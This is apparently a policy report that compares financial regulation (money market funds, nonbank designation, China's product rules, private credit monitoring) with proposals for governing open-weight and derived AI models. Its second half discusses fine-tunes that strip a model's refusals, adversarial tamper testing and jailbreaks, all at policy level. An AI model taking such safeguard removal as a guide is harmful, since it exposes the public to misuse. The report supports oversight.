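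The 2014 reform persuaded investors who wanted a stable price to switch to government funds, which greatly reduced the amount at risk. Investors withdrew about $100 billion from institutional prime funds in those two weeks, a third of what they had withdrawn from all prime funds in the worst week of 2008. But the reform also gave the investors who stayed in prime funds a stronger reason to run.

In July 2023, the SEC abolished funds' power to block withdrawals and cut the link between fees and the liquidity threshold. It raised the minimum share of assets that a fund could turn into cash within a week from 30% to 50%. When investors withdraw more than 5% of an institutional prime fund in a day, the fund must now charge them the cost of selling assets, unless that cost is negligible. This addresses the real problem more directly, because departing investors pay for the damage they cause. No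 run like that of March 2020 has yet tested the new rules.

Several managers closed or converted institutional prime funds before the fee took effect in October 2024. Worldwide, short-term government funds grew by 19.4% that year and other money market funds by 6.1%, according to the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities in the world's main economies.

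### GE Capital and MetLife

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council place a nonbank firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter financial rules if the firm's distress or activities could threaten the country's financial stability. This designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the council's members, including the Treasury secretary. The council has designated four firms, and all had lost the status by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

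GE Capital, the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric, lent to businesses and consumers and relied heavily on short-term debt. In the 2008 crisis, it needed a government guarantee to keep borrowing. The council designated it in July 2013. General Electric announced in April 2015 that it would sell most of the business. GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half by the time the council released it in June 2016.

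Designation worked here as an incentive, since the firm could escape the extra rules by becoming less dangerous. But General Electric also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing, and it had found that finance companies without deposits could no longer earn good returns. Some of the business moved to firms with lighter rules. Wells Fargo, a bank, bought much of the commercial lending, while a Canadian pension investor bought Antares, which lends to companies owned by private equity firms. The system no longer depended on one huge, fragile lender, but nobody has established how much total risk fell.

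MetLife, a life insurer, sued after the council designated it in December 2014. In March 2016, a federal judge struck down the designation because the council had ignored its costs and had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into distress, which the council's own guidance required. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. MetLife also shrank, separating much of its American retail business into a new company in 2017, a move for which it had given the regulatory environment as one reason. The threat of designation may therefore have influenced MetLife even though it won in court.

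### The council's current policy

The court's reasoning still shapes the council's policy. A test that weighs costs against benefits depends heavily on how likely the firm is to fail. Imagine that a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, that supervision would halve the chance of failure, and that designation would cost $1 billion a year. If the firm has a 2% chance of failing each year, supervision prevents an expected loss of:

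$500 billion × (2% − 1%) = $5 billion a year

If the chance is only 0.2%, the benefit falls to $0.5 billion and the council should leave the firm alone. The test is reasonable in principle, because supervision is expensive and most large firms will not fail. But a regulator can rarely distinguish a 2% chance from a 0.2% chance in good times, when acting would help most.

The council adopted such a test in 2019 and dropped it in 2023. A March 2026 proposal (Federal Register, 2026) would restore it, and Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) link this change to the MetLife ruling. Under the proposal, the council would first try to address a risk by regulating the activity, and would consider designating a firm only if that failed. The proposal would also narrow the definition of a threat from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to those that could inflict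 "severe damage" on the economy.

The activities-first policy avoids singling out one firm while its competitors continue the same activity, and it would let the council ask an agency in writing what it plans to do about a risk. But the council can't write the activity rules itself. The policy also handles leverage and short-term funding poorly, if Borio and colleagues are right that those risks come from combinations of activities. Public Citizen and two other campaign groups object in their *Comment to FSOC* that the proposal would make it harder to designate dangerous firms.

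The 2026 guidance was not final in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), the official account of the 29 September meeting, mentions no vote on it. The 2023 version applies until the council adopts the new one.

In practice, the difference has been small. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* reports that the council has designated no firm in over a decade. A group of government inspectors found that its designation committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The council explained that it had selected no company to consider. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies*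 (2026) suggests changing the charter to require meetings only when the committee has a company to review.

### China's rules for investment products

Chinese regulators faced lending that passed through long chains of firms. A bank would sell savers a wealth management product, an investment it kept off its balance sheet, though most savers assumed the bank would repay them. The bank passed the money to a trust company or a securities firm, which might pass it on again before it reached a property developer or a local government's company. Rules often prevented the bank from making the same loan directly. Each firm had its own regulator, and no regulator could easily see the whole chain.

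In April 2018, the central bank and other regulators issued common rules for all asset management products, whichever type of financial institution sold them. A product could invest in only one other layer of products, and regulators had to look through the layers to identify the final investors and assets. Firms could no longer promise to repay savers in full, and they had to show gains and losses in a product's price. They also could not repeatedly sell short-term products to fund a long-term loan that had no active market.

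Like the Spanish rule on conduits, these rules applied regardless of legal form. They also covered products that no bank backed. Firms were supposed to comply by the end of 2020, but regulators gave them another year.

China's banking regulator reported in 2020 that shadow banking assets, by its broad measure, fell from 100.4 trillion yuan at their 2017 peak to 84.8 trillion at the end of 2019, a drop of 16%. The rules were not the only cause, because the government had begun a wider campaign against risky borrowing in 2017. The regulator was also responsible for the policy its figures describe.

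Private companies bore much of the cost. State-owned companies could usually borrow from banks, while private ones relied more on shadow lenders. Outstanding trust loans and other off-balance-sheet credit shrank by about 2.9 trillion yuan in 2018. Chinese companies defaulted on roughly 120 billion yuan of bonds that year, then a record, and private companies accounted for most of the defaults. The economists Zhe Geng and Jun Pan found that investors began to demand much higher returns from private companies than from comparable state-owned ones, and that the private companies' performance deteriorated.

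The rules did not remove the risk of a run. When bond prices fell in late 2022, savers could see the losses in their products' prices and many withdrew their money, which forced managers to sell more bonds. Some business also stayed outside the rules. Zhongzhi, a conglomerate that sold investments largely through companies without a financial licence, admitted in November 2023 that it owed at least 420 billion yuan and had assets of about 200 billion.

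Trust companies have also started to grow again, and their assets rose by 20.8% worldwide in 2024, mostly in China. The FSB attributes the Chinese growth to changes in the companies' business after new regulation of asset management, so it could reflect safer activities rather than a return of the old ones.

### Counting the whole market

The strongest argument for monitoring the whole market is that bank regulators' tools cover so little of it. The two main American tools that can be tightened during a boom are bank stress tests and an adjustable capital requirement. Arseneau and colleagues found that the two together cover only about a third of the assets held by institutions under prudential regulation.

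The FSB has measured non-bank finance every year since 2011. Its latest report, from December 2025, covers 29 jurisdictions that produce more than 90% of the world's output. Non-banks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of all financial assets, and their assets grew twice as fast as banks' assets that year.

Most of that total belongs to entities that don't resemble banks, such as pension funds and funds that hold shares. The FSB therefore separates out the entities that lend, or help others to lend, in ways that could cause bank-like trouble. It classifies them by economic function, such as making loans that depend on short-term funding, so a new kind of company can enter the count without a change in the law. This narrower group held $76.3 trillion. The figure probably overstates the danger, because the FSB doesn't account for rules or precautions that already reduce the risk.

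The Bank of England has gone further by asking firms how they would behave. In 2022, a fall in British government bond prices forced pension funds to sell bonds to raise cash, and the Bank had to buy £19.3 billion of them to stop the spiral of falling prices and forced sales. It then ran an exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms, and published the results in November 2024. Each firm described what it would do over ten days of imagined market turmoil. The Bank combined the answers and asked the firms to respond to one another's actions.

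Some funds turned out to be counting on loans that their banks did not intend to make. No firm could have discovered this by testing itself. The exercise also found that pension funds would cope better than in 2022, partly because regulators had since required larger cash buffers. But regulators acted after a real crisis, so the buffers are not evidence that monitoring prompts them to act in time.

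An FSB count creates no duties either, because FSB decisions are not legally binding. The count has given authorities shared definitions and a record of where finance is growing, but the power to act remains with national regulators. The information can also be hard to obtain. Wood (2026), in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots*, reports that data-sharing rules are hampering efforts to deal with threats in government bond markets.

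### Private credit as the current test

Private credit has grown quickly enough to test this kind of monitoring. American private credit vehicles held about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, up from roughly $240 billion in 2012, or growth of about 17% a year. The asset figures come from a Federal Reserve note published in November, Stefanescu's *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026).

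The authorities taking part in the 2025 international count could identify only about $0.5 trillion of private credit, against commercial estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. They had no standard definition and often could not tell whether a fund had made a loan or bought it from a bank. Many also did not supply figures, and the eight jurisdictions whose estimates the FSB broke down did not include the United States.

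Private credit also mostly falls outside the FSB's narrower group. The FSB defined that group before the market's recent growth, to identify lenders vulnerable to runs. Many private credit funds borrow little and do not let investors withdraw early. In that respect they are safer than the conduits were, so leaving them out is defensible. But the companies that borrow from them may have a lot of debt, and losses can spread through the funds' ties to banks.

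The FSB (2026) published a report on these risks in May. Banks' direct exposure appeared to be under 0.5% of their assets. The authorities' data showed about $220 billion of loans and credit lines, but PwC notes that commercial estimates could be more than twice as high. The report also describes "circles of risk". For example, a bank might pay a fund to cover the first $10 million of losses on some loans, and also lend the fund $6 million of that money. If the loans lost the full $10 million and the fund had no other assets, the fund couldn't repay the $6 million, so the bank would bear most of the loss it had paid to avoid.

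Recent failures support the concern about hidden links, since the report found that some became clear only after borrowers had defaulted. The week it came out, HSBC reported an unexpected $400 million loss linked to the collapse of the British mortgage lender Market Financial Solutions, according to The Standard's *Watchdog flags risks in banks growing private credit ties*. None of these defaults disrupted the wider market, but private credit on this scale has never been through a long recession.

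So far, authorities have responded mainly by collecting better information. The FSB asked them to close gaps in their data and agree on definitions. In October 2026, the Federal Reserve published Stefanescu's *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States*, on adding the market to the country's official financial statistics. The Bank of England began a second exercise, on private equity and private credit, in December 2025 and planned to report in early 2027. Gustavo Pessoa argues in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that monitoring is only the first step. He wants supervisors to have the legal authority to monitor non-banks whose activities create bank-like risks, without regulating every fund as a bank.

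### How the designs compare

The table applies the four tests of a perimeter to each design, including the rules that made banks count conduits as their own. "Weak" marks a judgement based on limited or indirect evidence.

| Design | Did activity stay inside the perimeter or return? | Did total risk fall? | Did the result last? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidating conduits | Yes in Spain; partly in the US after 2009 (weak, because the crash came first) | Unclear; Spain still had a banking crisis | Yes in Spain; the 2003 US rule failed within about a year | Also burdens useful conduits |
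| Money fund rules | Yes; about $1 trillion moved to government funds | Partly; less money was at risk, but investors ran again | The move lasted; the 2014 fee and withdrawal rules did not | Banks and companies lost a source of funding |
| Designating firms | Partly; GE Capital sold businesses both to banks and to non-banks | Probably at GE Capital; unknown for the system (weak) | No; no firm has been under designation since 2018 | Lawsuits, and costs for the firm |
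| China's product rules | Partly; shadow banking shrank by 16% by 2019 | Probably (weak, because a wider campaign overlapped) | Mostly, though trust companies are growing again (weak) | Private companies lost credit |
| Market-wide monitoring | No direct effect | Unknown (weak) | Yes, but definitions lag behind the market | Can reveal a risk that nobody has the power to reduce |

The money fund rules look worse on total risk partly because a panic hit within four years of their taking full effect. No comparable run has tested the American rules on conduits since 2010, and no designated firm went through a crisis while under the Federal Reserve's supervision.

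## What the financial record implies for AI rules

The Spanish rule on conduits could keep activity inside the regulatory perimeter because every conduit depended on a bank. Regulators had more trouble with independent lenders and foreign branches. AI systems built from an evaluated model divide similarly, by whether they still depend on the model's developer.

### What still connects a system to its developer

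An agent that a start-up builds on a closed model sends a request to the model's developer at every step. The developer can monitor or limit those requests, or cut off access, which would stop the agent from working. A conduit depended on its sponsoring bank in much the same way, because investors wanted the bank's guarantee before they would buy the conduit's commercial paper.

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs nothing more from its developer. The closest financial counterpart is an independent lender, though some of those lenders still borrowed from banks. If the developer is abroad, the problem also resembles the one the UK regulator faced with foreign bank branches in London, whose capital requirements it could not set.

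| AI system | Closest financial counterpart | Link to the original developer | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on a developer's API | Conduit | Every request | The developer, and regulators through it |
| Model tuned on a developer's service | Conduit | The training data and every request | The developer, and regulators through it |
| Model distilled from a closed model | Independent lender that started with bank money | Only while someone collects the answers | The developer at first, then whoever regulates the new model |
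| Downloaded derivative | Independent lender | None | Model hosts, cloud providers, and regulators of whoever altered it |
| Foreign open-weight release | Foreign lender | None | The home government, and domestic hosts and cloud providers |

The comparison between AI developers and conduit sponsors works well for control but badly for who pays for losses. A sponsor had already promised to cover most of its conduit's losses, and the capital charge made it hold capital against them. A developer doesn't automatically pay when a customer's agent harms someone, so a law has to make it pay through fines or liability. A start-up that loses access to one model can also connect the same scaffold to another, including an open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

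### Where the comparison fails

In the UK, foreign branches replaced only about a third of the lost lending, partly because they were much smaller than the regulated banks. An uncensored derivative has no such limit, because copying a model costs almost nothing and one upload can supply everyone who wants it. A rule that stops 99 out of 100 people from sharing a model may achieve little if the remaining person shares it.

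Downloaded model weights also remain usable without further funding. Conduits, by contrast, depended on investors buying their commercial paper, and when investors stopped in 2007, the amount outstanding fell by more than a third within five months. AI regulators cannot rely on the effects of a mistake to shrink over time in this way, so decisions made before release matter more than they do in finance.

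Finally, an examiner can add up a bank's loans and compare them with its capital, but a model has no balance sheet, and no accounting rule defines how to measure its capability. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes adapting bank regulators' tools to AI and acknowledges this weakness. It adds that no market constantly reprices a developer's risk, and that nobody could stop a misaligned system from spreading the way a central bank stops a run by lending money. Koonin (2026) likewise argues that the difficulty of verification makes enforcing AI rules fundamentally different from enforcing earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

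### Making the developer answer for foreseeable changes

One proposal, similar to the conduit rule, would require the original developer to account for what others will probably do with its model. The developer would test a deliberately altered version, leave a safety margin and widen access in stages. Tse et al. and Casper et al. both support this approach for open-weight models.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a closed one. They compare society's ability to absorb harm with the model's capability, the people who could misuse it and the conditions in which those people would run it. Under their framework, developers would publish the weights of models in the green zone, restrict or stage the release of those in the yellow zone, and withhold those in the red zone. But the framework gives no formula for combining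 the four factors, so two developers could put the same model in different zones.

Past improvements could help set the margin. GLM-5.3 scored 30 percentage points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which has the same base model. A 30-point margin would cover similar improvements, but it would also restrict many models that never become dangerous.

In a staged release, the developer learns from limited access before giving up control. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a sequence that can start with a small group of API users, then move to general access, hosted fine-tuning, and finally published weights. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in that stage.

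The company tested its open-weight model, Inkling, by training versions of it to comply with harmful requests. These versions performed about as well on dangerous tasks as existing open-weight models. Four outside organisations also tested the model before release. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. Developers can therefore run a tampering evaluation before release, but Inkling was not among the most capable models, and the decision would be harder for one that was.

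Casper and colleagues also consider running part of a model on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. The developer would keep some control, but the device and server would have to communicate for every response, which would slow the model down. Researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the part on the server.

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, raise the main objections to relying on the original developer. No developer can foresee every modification, and many controls are impractical once the weights are public. A developer that fears punishment may also forbid harmless changes. They still expect rules on original developers to be necessary, because those developers can act before anyone modifies the model.

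In the United States, a law requiring approval before publishing model weights could also face a free-speech challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system in case they are.

This proposal fits closed models well because the developer can act on what it learns after release. For open weights, it is mainly useful for deciding whether to publish them. It also depends on developers running the tests. Tse and colleagues call testing after adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step. Z.ai helped write their framework, but its model card for GLM-5.3 lists no such test.

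### Rules on the firm instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. Its example rule would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. The paper estimates that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. Their duties could range from disclosure to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear plants.

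A model-based rule has to define when an altered model becomes a new one. A firm-based rule could instead require a company to report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems. The company would also report any major decision likely to increase them, whether to train a model further or to add a new scaffold. Such a rule would require Z.ai to report its move from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, if it covered Z.ai.

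Bank regulation offers some support for this approach. Borio and colleagues favour entity-based rules when the danger comes from a combination of activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a similar case in AI, in which a company owns a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that contains it. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous together. Supervisors who look at the whole company could notice this danger, but not if an outsider combined models from two companies.

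A company might try to avoid the threshold by dividing $1.5 billion of research equally among three subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators can already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. A fixed spending threshold also avoids some of the problems of designating American nonbanks, which required a vote on each firm and led MetLife to sue.

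A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They warn that strict limits on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they favour investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a higher standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse. This protection runs counter to the conduit rule, which made the sponsor bear more of the cost of what its vehicles did. Ball's scheme could still reduce risk if the private bodies demand more than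 courts would, but competition for paying developers gives them a reason to demand less. Ball includes safeguards against this.

A compulsory alternative is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. According to Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering one that would bind all frontier developers and be supervised by a government agency. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body or the body to stifle the industry. The article proposes designing its governance carefully to address these concerns.

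### Duties on people who modify models

Rules on modifiers would cover derivatives directly. Williams and colleagues suggest a narrow version. If the original model is already regulated, modifiers who knowingly and significantly weaken its safeguards, or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk, would have to register and show either that the risk remains acceptable or that they have reduced it.

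This would include many changes that Europe's one-third compute rule misses. A person who deliberately removes a regulated model's refusals would have duties even if the training costs almost nothing. Williams and colleagues also suggest treating heavy computing use as a warning sign, perhaps at 10% of the threshold for the original model. With the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, that would be 10^24 FLOP, over 200,000 times the compute used for the fine-tune in the earlier worked example. For ordinary fine-tuning, the question about safeguards therefore matters far more than the compute threshold.

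Ordinary training data can also weaken refusals by accident. In that case, the modifier has duties only if there is another reason to suspect danger, such as a warning from the original developer. A simple test of whether the model complies with harmful requests before and after training could provide that reason, and a company selling products to the public could reasonably run one.

Aviation regulators already treat modifications similarly. A company that changes a certified aircraft may need a supplemental certificate covering the change's effect on the whole aircraft. But aviation companies are easier to find than anonymous uploaders, who are unlikely to register. Williams and colleagues also worry that rules for modifiers would burden start-ups and be hard to enforce against so many people. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and duties on original developers, and adding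 duties on modifiers only if altered models cause enough harm. That order is sensible for most models, but waiting for harm is risky when the weights cannot be recalled.

### Triggers based on capability

Any of these rules needs a way to decide which models it covers. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways developers can reach frontier capability while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or using more compute when the model runs. It concludes that compute is still useful for identifying models that need a closer look, but cannot be used to govern what happens after training.

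*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the frontier by performance, as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 is six months behind, so it would qualify whatever its training compute. Because the definition includes systems, it also covers scaffolds. A small model fine-tuned only for biology could still fall outside the definition, because it would do poorly on general tests.

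*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives examples of narrower triggers, such as a model's score at identifying software vulnerabilities, and of triggers based on impact, such as its number of commercial users. Impact triggers may be a reasonable way to find widely used agents, but they come too late for open-weight models, which have already spread by the time they have many users.

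Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties. Government institutes can reduce this problem by running the tests themselves. A workable arrangement would use compute, spending or general test scores to decide whom to test, and dangerous-capability tests to decide what duties follow.

### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

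Bank regulators could influence independent lenders through the banks that funded them. Model hosts and cloud providers offer AI regulators a similar indirect route to people who alter open-weight models. Tse and colleagues describe distribution platforms and the businesses that deploy models as the main places left for identity checks and monitoring after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

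A host could label or test risky models, verify who downloads them and remove the worst, but it would have to choose which ones to examine. If a basic safety test cost $100, testing all three million models on Hugging Face would cost $300 million, while testing the 6,500 labelled as uncensored would cost $650,000. But uploaders could avoid a test based on labels by removing the label. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help a host recognise renamed derivatives.

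Cloud providers are better placed to notice expensive modifications. The attacker that OpenAI imagined could afford the equivalent of nearly 700 chips running constantly for a month. A provider could reasonably ask such a customer what the chips are for. Removing a model's refusals takes far less computing and would look like any other small job, so checks on large customers would not catch it.

Users can also move to another host, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people. Tse and colleagues point out that the original model's use restrictions don't reliably carry over to uploaded derivatives. Host duties would mainly make dangerous derivatives harder for casual users to find, which is worthwhile if amateurs gain most from them. The duties would do little against a criminal group that already has a copy.

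### Monitoring and buffers across the industry

Mehta proposes combining an early-warning system with requirements that rise with risk. Developers, researchers and government testers would report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government coordinator, which would pass each report to specialists who already have a response planned. The coordinator could also notice when the same jailbreak works on several companies' models, a pattern each company might miss on its own.

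The requirements would depend partly on a score:

effective compute-at-risk = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

A model's score would be its training compute multiplied by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, with an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5, would score 4 × 10^25. If the developer isolated it and its reach fell to 0.01, the score would drop to 8 × 10^23. A higher score would bring stricter controls, such as network isolation or independent audits. Requirements would also rise when capability across the industry was growing quickly.

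A second measure counts hours of adversarial testing and gives more credit to independent testers with deeper access. Under Mehta's illustrative multipliers for access, 1,000 hours through an ordinary API count as 200, while 250 hours with full access to the model's weights count as 250, if the testers are equally independent. Developers would therefore have a reason to give outside testers deeper access.

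Financial monitors often found risks they had no power to reduce. Mehta addresses this by linking the measurements to controls. But AI companies could choose flattering estimates of autonomy or reach, much as banks chose favourable assumptions when calculating the risk of their assets. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that uses its own models must still set its total risk-weighted assets at no less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard calculation. Mehta suggests a similar floor for AI, and outside audits.

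The coordinator could also misuse its position, for example by forcing companies to help intelligence agencies. Mehta therefore wants regular votes on whether it should continue and legal limits on how it uses the reports. The American agencies he has in mind have no power to require the reports, so he proposes a voluntary pilot.

The proposal's largest gap is that it covers only systems that developers use internally, and leaves external releases and people who ignore the rules to later work. Training compute is also a weak starting point for scoring derivatives, since a fine-tune that uses little compute can make a model more dangerous while barely changing its score. For now, the early-warning reports look more useful than the buffers, because they could improve the response to a new danger even if nobody can measure the danger exactly.

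### Three test cases

The table applies the five proposals to a hobbyist who publishes an uncensored fine-tune, a start-up that sells an agent built on a closed model, and a foreign company that releases open weights.

| Proposal | Hobbyist's fine-tune | Start-up's agent | Foreign open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer answers | Only through tests and decisions before release | Yes; it can test, watch and cut access | Only if the developer or its government agrees |
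| Rules on the firm | Cover the original developer if it is large enough | Cover the model's developer, not the start-up | Hard to enforce without a local business |
| Duties on modifiers | Yes, if the original model is regulated, but an anonymous uploader may ignore them | Possibly, if the scaffold creates a serious new risk | Cover local modifiers, not the original release |
| Hosts and cloud providers | Can remove public copies, not private ones | Add little, since the developer already controls access | Can limit local distribution and large-scale use |
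| Monitoring and buffers | Could spot a popular model, but outside Mehta's proposal | Shared reports could help, but outside Mehta's proposal | Can give warning, but cannot stop the release |

Williams and colleagues would allow an exemption if the developer has shown that the original model is not dangerous without its refusals, and most hobbyists could then continue their work without registering. If the original is dangerous without them, the best time to act was before its release, and hosts can only reduce the damage.

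The start-up is the easiest case. The model's developer can test likely scaffolds before release and monitor the agent afterwards. But the developer may not know which databases or payment systems the agent can reach, so the start-up should be responsible for the permissions it grants. UK AISI's incident with internet access shows why those permissions should be checked separately.

None of the five proposals reliably covers the foreign release. Basel III's reciprocity works because regulators in many countries agreed to apply one another's requirements, and no such agreement exists for open weights. China's government has encouraged open models while calling for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims.

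*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the United States had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its main trade blacklist by mid-October. It has preferred narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) questions whether anyone could carry out a full ban.

A country that cannot prevent a foreign release can still prepare for it. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 about a week before Moonshot planned to release the weights. That is enough time to warn hospitals and software companies about a new ability, but probably not enough to repair all the systems it threatens. Giving the institutes earlier access would help more than having a better test on release day.

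### Costs to research, small firms and defenders

Strict rules on open weights would deprive researchers of access they need. Thinking Machines points out that researchers would not have discovered how shallow refusals are without studying open weights directly. Giving vetted researchers access could preserve some of this work, but the developer or a government would then choose who may examine the model.

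*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to open-weight release, and CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests some future weights might be available only to verified users. A tiered system would let most open research continue if governments reserved the strictest tier for models with dangerous abilities. It would offer less protection if even one verified user leaked the weights.

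Testing costs fall hardest on small firms. If a full evaluation costs $500,000, it takes 0.05% of the budget of a developer spending $1 billion a year, but 25% of the budget of a start-up spending $2 million. Requiring every firm to run one could therefore strengthen the largest developers, so firms that modify an existing model should be able to rely on the original tests and examine only what they changed.

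*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that American technology companies, including those three, signed a July 2026 open letter saying such restrictions would harm competition and push users towards Chinese systems. Anthropic, which sells closed models, also opposes blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The leakage the companies predict is plausible because Chinese open-weight models are already close substitutes. As with the leveraged lending guidance, though, expected leakage doesn't by itself show that a rule is too strict.

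A badly timed restriction hurts defenders most. They need capable models early enough to find and fix flaws, but each extension of access gives attackers another chance to obtain the model. Staged release works better than immediate publication or a permanent ban, provided the stages last long enough for defenders to act. In the two weeks that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, a browser developer that ships weekly updates could have released two sets of fixes, while a hospital or factory that updates its software twice a year would probably have installed none.
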